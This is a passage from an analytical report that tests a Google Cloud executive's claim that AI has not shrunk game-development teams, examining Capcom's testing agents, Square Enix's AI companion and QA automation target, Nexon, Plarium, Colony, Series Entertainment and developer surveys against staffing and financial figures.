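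Google's publicity also makes the agents sound more independent than they are. Its release contrasts them with "rigid, manual scripts", but the engineers say they divided the story into segments, such as a conversation or a boss fight, and wrote scripts for each. They used fixed rules for most actions because rules are easier to correct when the game changes daily. Writing and maintaining all this creates new work, but most of it goes to programmers, while most of the work the agents remove was done by testers.

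### Are they human hours?

Google said in its 22 April release that the agents run for more than 30,000 hours a month. Five days later, Capacity reported the figure as 30,000 hours of human labour saved. In August, Buser told Gizmodo about "an extra 30,000 human hours of toil that humans don't have to do".

The engineers' account supports Google's original wording. According to Inven Global, they said the system automates over 30,000 hours a month of "aging tests". These are machine hours, during which a game runs for a long time to reveal crashes and other faults that appear only with use.

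At 160 hours a month, 30,000 human hours would be the work of about 188 full-time testers, equal to 6% of Capcom's developers. But a computer can run for 720 hours in a 30-day month, so about 42 computers running nonstop could do the same hours. Virus.hr's *Capcom is using AI to reduce the burden of large AAA projects*, a summary of the 4Gamer interview, says the system is in use on six to eight projects. If the hours are spread evenly, each project gets the equivalent of five to seven computers running nonstop.

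Converting the agents' hours into jobs requires knowing how long a person takes to do what an agent does in an hour. An agent may spend most of the night walking through places where nothing is wrong, and one person can watch several machines during an aging test. An agent may also do some checks much faster than a person.

It also matters how much of the testing Capcom would otherwise have paid for, which is unknown. It very probably would not have hired 188 people to play its games through the night. According to Virus.hr, some checks, such as looking for visual faults across large areas, would take people 3,000 to 5,000 hours. That is 19 to 31 months of work for one tester, and a studio facing that much work would probably check only a sample. Capcom also says that problems it could once check in a dozen places now need hundreds or thousands of checks. Much of the agents' work is therefore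 probably testing that nobody would otherwise have done.

Some of the agents' testing replaced people's work, because Capcom used to check finished versions by hand. Suppose, as an invented example, that Capcom would have paid people to do a tenth of this testing, and that a person does in half an hour what an agent does in an hour. The agents then replace 1,500 human hours a month, or about nine testers. If Capcom would have paid people to do half the testing, and people and agents work at the same speed, the agents replace 94 testers. The 30,000 hours alone aren't enough to tell which figure is closer.

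### A company that keeps hiring

Capcom's *Consolidated Financial Results for the Fiscal Year Ended March 31, 2026* (2026) reports 3,976 full-time staff, up 210 in a year. The number of developers rose from 2,846 to 3,011. In a presentation to investors the same day, Capcom (2026) said it planned to have 3,180 developers by March 2027.

| End of March | Full-time employees | Of which developers | Developers added in the year |
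|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3,206 | 2,369 | 84 |
| 2023 | 3,332 | 2,460 | 91 |
| 2024 | 3,531 | 2,675 | 215 |
| 2025 | 3,766 | 2,846 | 171 |
| 2026 | 3,976 | 3,011 | 165 |
| 2027 (plan) | 4,230 | 3,180 | 169 |

If Buser meant all of Capcom's developers, "the exact same size" is wrong because their number has grown, which helps his case. He may have meant the team on one game, but Capcom's figures don't give the sizes of individual teams.

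The staff growth up to March 2026 is weak evidence about the agents' effect, because three weeks later Google was still describing the platform as recently launched. The plan for 2027 is better evidence, because Capcom's managers already knew what the agents could do when they made it, and they still want to add about as many developers as in each of the past two years.

There is little sign that Capcom's growing headcount hides layoffs in one department, at least among full-time staff. Capcom's *Human Capital Information* gives the parent company 3,379 employees at the start of the year to March 2026. Only 2.6% of employees, or about 90 people, left for any reason that year, compared with 5.4% four years earlier. That is too few for Capcom to have dismissed a large team of its own testers.

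Capcom has reasons to hire that are unrelated to AI. In *Linking HR and financial strategies to maximize corporate value*, Miyazaki, who heads Capcom's finance and personnel, writes that games are getting larger and taking longer to make while Japan's labour force shrinks. Many of the people Capcom hired between 1993 and 1995 are now in their mid-fifties, and it needs younger staff to learn from them before they leave. The share of the parent company's developers who are in their fifties rose from 2.9% in 2019 to 12.9% in 2025.

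Competition for staff has also pushed up pay. Amber V reports in *Capcom expanded its workforce by over 200 employees in the past year* that average income including bonuses rose 7% last year to ¥10.13 million, or about $64,000. A company that struggles to find good developers has an obvious use for AI that saves them time, and little reason to dismiss them. Google also describes an agent that new employees can ask how veterans solved similar problems.

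### The testers who aren't in the count

Both of Capcom's staff tables cover only full-time employees. They exclude temporary employees, whom the company counts in some other statistics, such as the use of paid leave. They also exclude staff who retire at 60 and move to contracts. People at an outside testing firm wouldn't appear either.

If the agents have cost anyone work, it is most likely to be these people, and Capcom's headcount and turnover rate wouldn't show it.

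Capcom's research and development costs rose 12% last year, which higher pay and a larger staff can roughly account for. This year it plans to raise them by 15%, while the number of developers grows by about 6% and average pay by 4%. That leaves some extra money for things other than employees, but the figures don't show whether it will go to outside studios, equipment or AI.

### AI-generated ideas and human-made assets

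In February 2026 Capcom told investors, "We will not incorporate assets generated by AI into our game content." PC Gamer's *Capcom says it 'will not implement assets generated by AI'* (2026) reported the statement when Capcom published it in March. Capcom also said it would "actively" use generative AI to make development more efficient. According to the fuller translation in Push Square's *Capcom's Stance on Generative AI Is Interesting Following Grace's DLSS 5 Makeover* (2026), Capcom was exploring uses in graphics, sound and programming.

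A year earlier, Capcom had been trying out AI on work very close to artwork. Automaton's *Capcom is experimenting with generative AI* reported that the company was using it to come up with the "hundreds of thousands of ideas" a game needs. Even a background object in a fictional world, such as a television set, needs its own design. Automaton later wrote that this work seems to clash with the policy on assets, and suggested that Capcom may have changed its mind.

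The two are compatible if the policy covers only what ends up in the game. An AI model could generate fifty designs for a television, an art director could pick one, and an artist could build it by hand. Capcom doesn't seem to have dropped the idea. Buser still described this kind of work at Capcom in the present tense when he spoke to mobilegamer.biz in March, and the company's May presentation lists "draft generation" among its uses of generative AI, though those drafts could be text.

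On this reading, the policy protects the artist who builds the television but not the one who would have sketched the alternatives. It doesn't protect testers either, because Capcom's promise was about what players will see on the screen. Players who object to AI-generated art may not care whether a person or a program found the bugs.

### The October plan for the engine

On 2 October 2026 Capcom held a conference about the RE Engine, the in-house software it uses to build almost all its games. *Here's What Capcom Said About Using Generative AI In The RE Engine* (Haddick, 2026) reports that the company wants to turn it into an "engine for the AI generation". Capcom has published the code of two of the engine's tools so that AI models can learn how they work. New agents will play unfinished versions of a game, log faults, look for problems with graphics, memory and speed, and suggest fixes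 for human developers to make.

Buser told Gizmodo in August that Capcom's agents "propose solutions", as if they already did, but Haddick describes this as something the new agents will be able to do.

The plan extends AI from testers' work into programmers' work. International Business Times UK's *Resident Evil Developer Capcom Details RE Engine REX Plan* (2026) reports that Capcom will gradually add tools for AI-assisted programming as well as testing, while keeping its policy on assets. If an agent finds a bug, writes the report and drafts the fix, a programmer can handle more bugs a day. Capcom could then release games with fewer bugs or assign fewer programmers to fixing them.

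"AI is not a replacement for humans," Capcom said at the conference. Abe had said in the spring that the goal was "to replace the routine tasks" that come with creative work. Those statements are consistent for a programmer who spends a few hours a week on routine tasks, but they are harder to reconcile for a tester who does routine checks all day, because an AI that took over those checks would be doing the tester's whole job.

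### How far Capcom supports Buser

Capcom runs testing agents for tens of thousands of hours a month and still plans to employ more developers, which shows that a studio that automates testing on a large scale doesn't have to shrink. For full-time staff, this supports what Buser told Gizmodo about team sizes.

But Capcom is an easy case for Buser. He blames the industry's layoffs on rising costs and falling profits, and Capcom's operating profit has risen for thirteen years in a row, to ¥75.3 billion on sales of ¥195.4 billion. By his account, Capcom has little reason to cut staff, with or without AI. A publisher using similar agents while its profits fell would be a much harder test of his claim. Google also chose to feature Capcom in its publicity, so the company may not be typical of Buser's customers.

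Capcom's growth does not prove that AI took no work, since the company might have hired even more people without the agents. The best evidence would be a comparison of the hours that people, including contractors and suppliers, spent testing *Monster Hunter Stories 3* and the game before it. Square Enix could supply the same comparison, since it is also automating its testing with Gemini, according to Automaton's *Square Enix debuts AI-powered QA testing platform* (2026).

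Capcom's staff count for March 2027 will be a weaker test, but anyone can check it. AI will be only one possible reason if the company falls well short of 3,180 developers. But if it reaches that number after a full year of using the agents, it will be hard to argue that they have eliminated many full-time developer jobs there.

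## Square Enix, Nexon and Plarium

Buser made a specific claim about the size of Capcom's team, but mobilegamer.biz's report of his Gamescom talk includes no such claim about Square Enix, Nexon or Plarium. It mentions only briefly that Square Enix uses Google's AI for NPCs, Nexon uses it to moderate chat and Plarium uses it to process data.

The value of these examples as evidence about jobs depends on who did the work before. No Square Enix employee ever kept each player company and chatted about the game, so a character that does this is an added feature. We would expect a company that adds one to keep its whole team, so the fact that it did is not evidence about displacement, the loss of a job or paid work because AI now does the tasks. Testing and moderation are different because companies already pay people to do them. If AI takes over a tester's checks, the company has to find the tester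 other work or stop paying for those hours.

Buser therefore used the less informative of two possible examples from Square Enix. The company is also automating its testing with Gemini and has published a target for how much of that work it wants to automate.

### The talking slime in *Dragon Quest X Online*

In March 2026 Square Enix announced Chatty Slimey, an AI companion for *Dragon Quest X Online*, a fourteen-year-old multiplayer online role-playing game. "New players won't feel lonely wondering where to start playing," said Takashi Anzai, the head of development, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Square Enix has partnered with Google to put an AI chat bot*. Pineda reports in *Dragon Quest X Game to Add AI Companion Character* that the company presented Chatty Slimey at a joint briefing with Google Cloud and invited players to apply for a closed trial.

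The engineers explained the design at a Google Cloud event in Tokyo in late July, which ASCII.jp's *「ドラクエXの世界観を壊さない」Gemini実装* (2026) covers in detail. When a player types a message in the game's chat or sends a sticker, it passes through a security layer to an agent that handles conversations started by players. A separate agent starts conversations when something happens in the game, such as the player logging in, taking a photo or changing equipment. Either agent passes the request to a more specialised one, which drafts a reply. Other software then processes the wording, picks a fitting emotion and generates the voice, and the reply goes back through the security layer to the player.

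For the trial, the companion had to comment on its surroundings, recommend quests and remember what the player had told it the day before. The engineers also expect to let it look up stored information before answering.

The voice is the part that comes closest to doing somebody's job. Sakuma, a programmer in Square Enix's AI and engine division, said the team considered ordinary text-to-speech software, which was good enough for human speech but not for a game character. They chose Google's Gemini Live API, a service for real-time conversation, because they could adjust the slime's intonation, energy and peculiar sentence endings with written instructions.

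In a conventional game, an actor and a voice director would do that. But an actor can't record replies to questions players haven't asked yet, so Square Enix could not have hired one for this job. A writer or an actor lost work only if the company would otherwise have made a companion with scripted lines, and ASCII.jp mentions no such plan.

The companion did, however, create some new work for programmers. Square Enix runs the agents on a Google service that reduces this work by handling much of the server management.

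Buser described the slime companion to Gizmodo as if it had already been released. "Now there's a little buddy," he said, who teaches newcomers how to play and in time becomes "like your best friend". But on 19 August, less than two weeks before Gizmodo published the interview, ASCII.jp reported that Square Enix was still developing it. The company had run a trial from April to May and was aiming for a full release in the second half of the game's current version. Even if the companion eventually answers questions that would have gone to support staff, it could hardly have affected their jobs by the time Buser cited it.

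### Gemini as a games tester

At the same event in Tokyo, Takeshi Aramaki, who runs the AI and engine division, showed a tool that tests games with Gemini. *Noch mehr KI* (Christian, 2026) reports that the tool analyses the screen image, works out what is happening in the game and sends the matching controller inputs. Aramaki played a video of it checking the in-game map and moving the character. According to Automaton, he said the company's developers needed AI that could also listen to a game's sounds and notice small changes on the screen.

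Capcom's engineers wrote fixed rules for most of what their testing agents do. Automaton describes Square Enix's tool as relying completely on AI to read the screen and choose the inputs. A short demonstration can't show whether that works across a whole game. If it does, Square Enix needs fewer programmers to write and maintain scripts, so automation creates less new work to offset the work it removes.

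Aramaki said Square Enix was automating because its developers' workload was growing. He said the company had started using Google's AI to shorten development and let developers spend more time on creative work. Neither Automaton nor Christian reports him saying anything about the number of testers.

### What automating 70% of testing would mean

Square Enix set its target before Aramaki's demonstration. Its *Progress Report on the Medium-Term Business Plan*, published in November 2025, gives the goal of having generative AI do 70% of the company's testing and debugging before 2028. A joint team of more than ten Square Enix engineers and researchers from the Matsuo–Iwasawa Laboratory at the University of Tokyo is developing the technology. The company says it wants to make testing more efficient and gain an advantage over competitors. It doesn't mention Google in connection with the target,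 so it is unclear how much of the 70% is supposed to come from the Gemini tool.

In the headline of *Square Enix aims to have AI doing 70 percent of its QA*, PC Gamer adds that this would be hard to do without laying off most of the testers. Whether that is right depends mainly on how much testing Square Enix does in 2027.

Suppose people now spend 100 hours testing part of a game. If AI does 70% of the testing and the total stays the same, people do 30 hours. If the total doubles, they do 60. They keep all 100 hours only if the total rises to about 333, with AI doing the other 233.

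Machine hours are cheap, so Square Enix could reach 70% by adding overnight checks like Capcom's, without cutting any tester's hours. But that would be a strange way to meet a target for making testing more efficient. The natural reading of "automate 70% of QA and debugging tasks" is that machines will do most of what people do now, and if that is what Square Enix means, PC Gamer's worry is reasonable.

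The target is also vague about what counts as a task, which could take a minute or a week. If the easiest 70% of tasks take up only 40% of testers' time, automating them would save 40 of every 100 hours, less any time spent dealing with the machines' mistakes. "Debugging" is ambiguous too. In English it usually means fixing faults, which is programmers' work, but Japanese game companies often use it to mean finding them.

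Square Enix could cut tester numbers without layoffs by not replacing people who leave, but probably not fast enough. The company had about two years from announcing the target to its deadline. To go from 100 testers to 30 this way, about 45% would have to leave each year. If a more ordinary 10% left each year, it would still have 81. The extra 51 would need other work inside the company, unless they were on temporary contracts or worked for an outside supplier.

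In June 2026 Japan's economy ministry said it would subsidise a Square Enix project under IP360, a programme that supports Japanese entertainment. The project is meant to lay the foundation for "fully automating the process" of testing games, from designing the tests to playing the game, spotting graphical faults and checking the text. According to Automaton, the project is very likely the Gemini tool.

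Test design, which means deciding what to test and how, matters most for Buser's argument. He told Gizmodo that AI leaves testers free for "higher-order creative aspects" of the job, but test design is among the more skilled parts of the work, and the subsidised project includes it. People would still have to judge whether the game is good, but that may not be enough work for everyone who now tests it.

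Square Enix's *Progress Report on the Medium-Term Business Plan*, published in May 2026, doesn't repeat the 70% figure. That is weak evidence that the company has backed away from the target, since the report has only one page on AI and Aramaki showed the testing tool less than three months later.

The page on AI describes a different example of AI taking over existing work, a tool from an employee contest that speeds up "lettering instructions" for manga, the notes that tell a typesetter how to set the dialogue. Christian mentions AI support for manga translation, probably the same tool, and links to an earlier article whose headline gives a hoped-for saving of 3,000 hours. If that is per year, it equals the work of one or two people. A publisher can easily adjust to a saving of that size, whereas automating most of its testing affects a whole occupation.

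### Job cuts overseas

Square Enix announced the testing target and a large reorganisation in the same November 2025 report. It said it would close overseas development studios and concentrate development in Japan. It was also cutting its overseas publishing organisation for big-budget games from 11 divisions to 4, which it expected to save more than ¥3 billion a year. The report doesn't give the number of jobs lost.

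AI isn't among the reasons the company gives. It calls its publishing organisation "overly layered and segmented" and says it had marketed games without starting from what customers want. It closed the studios after reviewing which games to make, under a policy of moving "from quantity to quality".

The location and timing of the cuts also make AI less likely to be the main cause. The closures were overseas, while the report lists the company's AI projects under the heading of promoting AI in Japan. The deadline for the testing target was still two years away, and Aramaki didn't show the Gemini tool until the following summer. Managers may have hoped that AI would help the Japanese teams take on more of the work, but they don't say so. Going by the published reasons, these cuts fit Buser's view that the industry's layoffs come from business problems.

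These cases fit less well with the idea that falling profits forced companies to cut jobs. Square Enix's operating profit rose 35% in the year to March 2026, to ¥54.7 billion. Its big-budget games made a profit of ¥14.1 billion, after losing ¥8.1 billion two years earlier. When it announced the reorganisation, it expected ¥11.8 billion in restructuring costs and lowered its net profit forecast by the same amount, to ¥16.9 billion. Net profit for the year was ¥29.6 billion, slightly above the original forecast. Some of the improvement came from outside game development, including large licensing fees from a card-game collaboration between *Final Fantasy* and *Magic: The Gathering*.

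"From quantity to quality" also fits poorly with Buser's hope that publishers will use the time AI saves to make more games. A company that wants fewer, better games can still keep its testers busy by making each game bigger or testing it more thoroughly. But it has ruled out the easiest way to give them work, which is to start another game.

Neither progress report gives the number of employees before and after the reorganisation. The 2026 report mentions expanded training for new employees, so the company was still hiring, but it doesn't give the number hired. A total for the whole group would reveal little about testing jobs, because it would fall if overseas studios closed even if every tester in Japan stayed, and it could hold steady while the company replaced testers with programmers. As with Capcom, the useful comparison is paid testing hours per game, here for 2025 and 2028.

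### Nexon and the moderation of chat

Buser told Gizmodo that real-time AI inside games is most widely used for "anti-toxicity", which means curbing insults and harassment between players, and that it often runs on Gemini. He said companies can easily calculate whether this pays because "toxicity leads to churn", meaning that abuse drives players away. He cited Nexon, the publisher of *MapleStory*, as a company that uses Google's AI for chat.

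In traditional moderation, a filter blocks messages that contain forbidden words, players report what gets through, and moderators read the reports and decide whether to warn or ban someone. Filters are easy to fool with odd spellings and are bad at context. They may block "I'm going to kill you", for example, which is a normal thing to say in a shooting game. A language model can consider the surrounding conversation and act on a message at once, whereas a moderator may not see it for hours.

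This kind of AI can add a service and take over work at the same time. Screening every chat message as players send it is a new service, because no company pays people to do that, but people already decide what to do about reports.

In a hypothetical game, moderators handle 2,000 reports a day. The company adds AI that removes the clearest abuse by itself, which cuts the number of reports to 1,000, but the AI also flags 1,000 doubtful messages that nobody had reported. The moderators still have 2,000 decisions to make, and players see less abuse. If the company then lets the AI decide the doubtful cases too, the moderators have only 1,000 decisions to make, and the company needs half as many moderators. The technology is nearly the same in both cases, but in the second the company trusts it more and pays for less human review.

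Buser's example doesn't show which of these is closer to what happened at Nexon. Mobilegamer.biz reports only that the company uses the AI for moderation. The article doesn't say who did the work before, how many moderators Nexon had or whether any left, and it quotes nobody from Nexon's management about AI or staffing. Moderators may also work for outside firms, in which case Nexon's headcount wouldn't include them.

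Nexon could still be a good example for Buser, and a more persuasive one than the talking slime, because AI could take moderation work from people. To show that it hasn't, he would need to give the number of moderators, both in-house and external, before and after the change.

### Plarium and its player data

Plarium makes *Raid: Shadow Legends*, a mobile role-playing game. In his March interview with mobilegamer.biz, Buser named Plarium as a major customer for "unifying data silos". A silo is a store of information that the rest of the company can't easily use. One database may record what players buy, another which levels they finish, and a third which advertisement brought them to the game. Once the company joins these records, an analyst no longer has to match them by hand to check whether players from a certain advertisement give up at a certain level.

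Joining databases doesn't require AI, but the next step, predicting what players want, often does. Google Cloud advertises that Plarium "predicts user preferences" with its technology. Such a system generally learns from what players did and estimates what each will want next, so that the game can show different people different offers. Companies were doing this long before generative AI, so Plarium is a poor test of the fear Buser was answering.

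It mainly affects the work of data analysts, marketers and live operations staff. Some of what it does is new, since nobody could choose offers by hand for each player of a popular mobile game. But it also saves analysts time they used to spend matching records, and a company could respond by asking them more questions or by employing fewer of them. The same is true of Square Enix, which, Buser told Capacity, uses Google's BigQuery data service to understand its players better.

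Buser and Google describe what Plarium does with its data, but they give no staffing figures and quote no statement from the company about jobs. Plarium's headcount would be hard to interpret anyway, because the Australian company Aristocrat sold it to the Swedish games group MTG in early 2025. New owners often merge departments or close projects, so any change in Plarium's staff numbers after it adopted Google's tools could mostly reflect the sale.

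## Colony and Series Entertainment

Square Enix, Nexon and Plarium added AI to games that already existed. At Gamescom Dev, Buser also praised the game Colony and the studio Series Entertainment, which both depend on AI. If AI makes new kinds of games possible and people pay for them, the companies that make those games will create jobs that would not otherwise exist.

Google showed *Colony*, a game by Parallel Studios, at its booth at the conference. Series Entertainment makes romance games for Netflix. Buser called the studio "AI-native", meaning that its founders built it around AI tools from the start.

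### How *Colony* turns words into objects

*Colony* is mostly a familiar kind of mobile strategy game, judging by BlockchainGamer.biz's *Parallel launches AI-powered Colony*. Players rebuild a settlement on a ruined Earth, gather resources, fight off attackers and raid one another's colonies. The main difference is an AI colonist. Players shape its personality and direct it by talking to it. When the colony has a problem, they can type any solution instead of picking one from a list, and the colonist decides how to act on it.

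Mobilegamer.biz reports that *Colony* showcases "real-time AI inference", meaning that a trained model generates output while people are playing. Most studios that use generative AI do so during development, when an artist can reject or repaint the result before players see it.

To make a helmet, a player describes it to a tool called the Fabricator. The game passes the description to Nano Banana, Google's image model, which draws a flat preview. If the player likes it, the game turns the picture into a 3D object that their character can wear. Each item costs Weave, an in-game currency. A character called Skipjack helps players invent working tools and weapons, but players must make these through the game's ordinary crafting system, with its costs and waiting times.

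The colonists run on Google's Gemini models. In his March article, Buser wrote that they have lasting memories and changing ambitions, and that they keep socialising and gathering resources while the player is away. A language model retains nothing by itself between requests, so a game like this has to store what has happened to a character and send the relevant parts to the model each time. If the character also acts while the player is away, the studio has to pay for those requests too.

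The released game may be less ambitious than first planned. BlockchainGamer.biz reports that Parallel originally planned independent characters with their own goals, but now puts more emphasis on ordinary strategy, conversations and AI-generated equipment. The site's account of the release doesn't mention colonists acting while the player is away, and players may need a subscription to type their own solutions. The cost of running the models could explain both.

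The Fabricator offers something new, since no artist could design a helmet for every player in seconds. But free mobile games often earn money from cosmetic items that artists make in advance, and a studio whose players generate their own items may need fewer made by artists. It also needs less from the writers who would have supplied a fixed list of solutions.

Some of that work moves to an earlier stage. In *YOU vs Zombies*, another game Google promotes, players describe a hero, such as a "fire-breathing ballerina", and Gemini models generate it. The developer, 10Six Games, first trained small add-ons to the models on its own art style and tone. Its chief executive, Susan Cummings, said, "we taught Gemini how we write". People had to create that style, but the studio can reuse it for any number of heroes without paying those people again.

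### Who is paying for *Colony*

Parallel began with blockchain games, which use the same kind of shared ledger as cryptocurrencies to record what players own. It raised $35 million in March 2024, according to *Parallel Studios raises US$35 million in financing from investors including Coinbase Ventures* (2024), an announcement by Fasken, the law firm that advised it. At the staff costs TechSpot gives for an expensive city, that would cover 50 employees for three to four years.

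Mobilegamer.biz writes that Parallel appears to have moved from blockchain to AI, but the two overlapped for some time before blockchain became less prominent. Parallel originally planned to give each AI character in *Colony* its own blockchain wallet. The first version, released in September 2025, ran only on a smartphone from the cryptocurrency network Solana. Parallel planned to spend the game's first three months of revenue on buying back its own crypto token, according to SolanaFloor's *Parallel Studios Debuts Colony Exclusively on Solana Seeker*.

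*Colony* came out worldwide on iPhone and Android on 3 September 2026, ten days after Buser's talk, so most people couldn't yet play the game when he recommended it. BlockchainGamer.biz's launch report gives no figures for downloads, ratings or revenue. In December, only three months after launch, it was still unclear whether enough players would pay for it.

Neither Google nor BlockchainGamer.biz gives the size of Parallel's team, but *Colony* has already created some paid work. Investors have probably covered much of the cost so far, and those jobs will last only if spending by players replaces that funding.

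### Where the 90% came from

The 90% time saving that Buser credited to Series goes back to a March 2025 press release, in which Series Entertainment announced that Google's technology was reducing its development cycles "by an estimated 90%". Later in the release, the company described the same gain as "a 90% acceleration in content creation". It gave no baseline or method for either figure.

Those two descriptions differ greatly. Taken literally, a 90% acceleration means working 1.9 times as fast, which saves 47% of the time. A 90% reduction means working ten times as fast. Content is also only part of a game, so even if AI produced all of it instantly, the pipeline would get 90% shorter only if content had taken up 90% of it.

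Buser has used the stronger version of the claim and strengthened it further. That same month, Buser (2025) left out the word "estimated" in *Living games are here*, writing that Series was "cutting development time by 90%". By August 2026, he was applying the figure to the "entire" pipeline.

A very large saving is at least possible at a studio like Series. It makes interactive fiction, in which players read an illustrated story and choose what their character says or does. Its titles include *Choices*, which has hundreds of stories, and two Netflix games based on the dating shows *The Ultimatum* and *Single's Inferno*. Generative AI is good at producing dialogue and pictures, and these games have no huge 3D world for testers to walk through, so a saving at Series is a poor guide to what Capcom could save on *Monster Hunter*.

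Other studios that rely heavily on AI have reported very uneven gains. In Mobilegamer.biz's *Seriously though*, the French publisher TapNation estimated that AI made asset creation about 90% faster but coding only 30 to 40% faster. If a game's production time were split equally between assets and code, these gains would reduce it substantially, but by well under 90%. The reduction would be about 37% if the estimates refer to speed, or 62% if they refer to time saved.

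A supplier can report a gain in a form that others can check. For example, Buser's March article says that a tool from Élisa Interactive cuts a typical scene-building task on Roblox from 17 minutes to under 20 seconds. That claim covers only one task, but it includes the time the task took without the tool.

Even if the schedule did shrink by 90%, the effect on jobs would be unclear, because a studio can finish a game sooner by putting more people on it. If the hours of work fell as much as the schedule, Series would need to make ten times as many games to keep everyone busy. In the press release, Series announced one new game that week and three more in the coming months. That is a fast pace, but the company didn't say how many games it released before.

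### A studio built for smaller teams

a16z's *Investing in Series AI*, in which the venture capital firm explains its first investment in the studio, predicts that AI will push the price of game content "effectively to zero in some cases" and let smaller teams make leading games. Series later raised another $28 million from investors including Netflix, according to AI News' *Series AI Raises $28M to Revolutionize Game Development with GenAI*.

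A studio that has used AI since its first day has no pre-AI team size to compare with. If it makes with 12 people what a rival makes with 60, and the rival closes, the net loss is 48 jobs, even though no team shrank because it adopted AI. Buser's test is whether teams have shrunk at companies that add AI, so it would miss this loss.

Series did take over one existing team when it bought Pixelberry, the maker of *Choices*, from Nexon in July 2024. Pixelberry had already been cutting jobs. Pixelberry Studios' *2024 Studio Update* attributes a round of layoffs to the closure of StoryLoom, a platform for independent writers that had not met its goals. LayoffTracker's *Pixelberry Studios* lists 120 affected employees in the official notice from that January. Series can't be responsible for those cuts because it didn't own the studio yet.

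After the purchase, the combined company had more than 120 people, its chief executive, Pany Haritatos, said in GamesBeat's *Series Entertainment acquires mobile studio Pixelberry*. Pixelberry laid off more staff in late March 2026. The number is unknown, and the company had made no statement when WN Hub published *Pixelberry Studios, the developer behind the game Choices, has implemented staff layoffs*. Emi Moore, a senior game writer, was among those laid off. Another writer called it the third wave of layoffs during their time there, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Pixelberry Studios reportedly lays off staff in another round of workforce reductions*.

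This could be the result of AI, weak sales or both. Series had announced a year earlier that some *Choices* stories contained AI-generated dialogue, and its technology chief, Josh English, said in SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud is helping gaming startups use AI to change the industry* (2025) that AI "radically reduces the cost involved" in new content. But neither WN Hub nor PocketGamer.biz quotes a former employee who blames AI, and Pixelberry had cut staff before Series owned it.

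The layoffs are still awkward for Buser. Five months after them, he held Series up as an example, and within a week Gizmodo published his remark that he couldn't think of any team that had got smaller. Unless Series replaced the people it laid off, a team at one of his showcase customers had shrunk. He could reply that he meant teams that shrank because of AI, but to claim that, he would need to know why Pixelberry cut its staff.

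### The missing breakthrough

Plunkett attacked Google's examples the day after Buser's talk. In a blog post, Buser had picked out three uses of AI in games: Square Enix's talking slime, *YOU vs Zombies*, and *Teammates*, a Ubisoft prototype in which players give spoken orders to AI squadmates. Plunkett called them "minor, annoying and deeply unpopular gimmicks". He asked where to find the role-playing game whose AI characters had won players' hearts, or the life simulation with an AI friend who is "*interesting*, and not just responsive". He didn't mention *Colony*, though it attempts something similar.

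Plunkett's best point is that AI was supposed to let studios release games in a fraction of the time, and they have had years to do it. Defenders of AI can answer that big games take five years or more, so it is too early to expect results. But that answer makes it harder to believe that AI has already made development ten times as fast.

He goes too far when he concludes that AI "cannot and never will be funny". A few years without a hit can't show that, especially while the models keep improving. He also admits he had only just heard of *YOU vs Zombies* when he dismissed it.

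Mobilegamer.biz, which is much friendlier to AI, had reached a similar view of the results in *Seriously though*, written in or after the second half of 2025. It found no breakthrough game that used AI in a new way for players, and no sign that studios were producing finished games in a fraction of the usual time. Tomi Huttula, who runs the studio Cosmic Lounge, replied that good AI tools take a long time to build. Kostantin Mitrofanov of Light Hour Games said the tools were immature and that AI was strongest where players don't notice it.

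Their own projects support them. In March 2024 Cosmic Lounge said its technology could produce a working prototype in six hours. More than a year later, its game *Pets & Puzzles* was still in a limited release in the United States. Light Hour, which said AI made its art tasks 5 to 20 times faster, built 13 versions of its game but was only settling on a concept after 19 months. AI had made experiments faster, and the developers spent much of the time they saved on more experiments, which is good for their jobs at least while somebody funds the work.

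Hits with an AI disclosure, such as *Arc Raiders*, show that players will buy a game made partly with AI, but the team shooter was invented without AI. As an example of an AI character, Buser pointed Gizmodo to Darth Vader in *Fortnite*, who can converse with players. *Fortnite* was already one of the world's biggest games before it added this feature. His example of a game with AI at its core was *Seed*, a life simulation by Klang Games. He had already promoted it in March 2025, and Gizmodo still described it as "upcoming" in August 2026.

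Huttula expected the big changes for players to come in games that rely on what users create, and Google seems to agree. *Google Wants You to Make AI Games* (Dean, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google launched Playground, an experimental website where people make games by describing them and then share them. Google Cloud advertises that users of a similar service, Verse8, have made more than 5,000 games with AI. That number reflects how easy the games are to make rather than how many people play them, and most of their makers are probably not doing it for a living. Professionals could still earn something from these games, because Unity, which sells software for building games, is connecting its own AI tool for Playground to its asset store, where creators can buy artwork.

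### From a conference stand to a payroll

Google's demonstration of *Colony* is decent evidence that players can type a description and get a 3D helmet, but very weak evidence about jobs. Those depend on how many people pay for the game, for how long, and how much of that money goes to staff and to Google for running the models.

Even if *Colony* became a hit, it would add fewer jobs across the industry than at Parallel. If playtime is as flat on phones as it is on PC and consoles, many of the game's players would be spending time and money they used to spend on other games, and the developers of those games would have less work.

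Another problem with a supplier's success story is that nobody has to update it. Google published the 90% figure while Series was announcing new games. Pixelberry's layoffs came a year later, and Buser was still repeating the figure that August.

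## What surveys of game developers found

Google chooses which customers appear in its publicity. Survey researchers can put similar questions to developers from hundreds of other companies, including people those companies have let go.

The surveys differ on how many developers use AI. Google Cloud put the share at 90%, while the Game Developers Conference (GDC), which has surveyed the industry for over a decade, put it at 40% in November 2026. Buser thinks the gap consists of developers who won't admit to using AI, but much of it probably has more ordinary causes.

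### The survey behind Google's nine in ten

The Harris Poll, an American polling company, surveyed 615 adults in game development for Google Cloud between 20 June and 9 July 2025. They worked in the United States, South Korea, Finland, Norway and Sweden, and 86% had employers with at least 500 staff worldwide, according to GamesBeat.

GamesBeat paraphrases the survey questions and describes the main result in two ways. It reports that 90% of developers have brought generative AI into their workflows, and elsewhere that 90% use "some form of AI" in them, which could include tools much older than ChatGPT. A "workflow" can also belong to a whole team, so a programmer who never uses AI but whose colleagues do might truthfully have answered yes.

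Harris also found that 97% of respondents believe generative AI is reshaping the industry. Respondents said it speeds up playtesting and balancing (47%), translation (45%) and coding (44%). Some 36% said they personally use it for level design, animation and dialogue. None of the results GamesBeat reports covers job losses or team size, so they bear on Buser's claim only indirectly.

Google has stretched at least one of these numbers. On its download page for the results, *The AI advantage*, Google Cloud tells studios that developers are already using AI "to automate repetitive tasks (95%)". That can't be right if only 90% use AI at all. GamesBeat reports instead that 95% say AI is reducing repetitive tasks, an opinion that developers who don't use AI can also hold.

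Harris gave a margin of error of 3.9 percentage points at a 95% confidence level. For a random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* answer yes, the margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 615 people, it is largest, at just under 4 points, when half of them say yes, and falls to about 2.4 points when 90% do.

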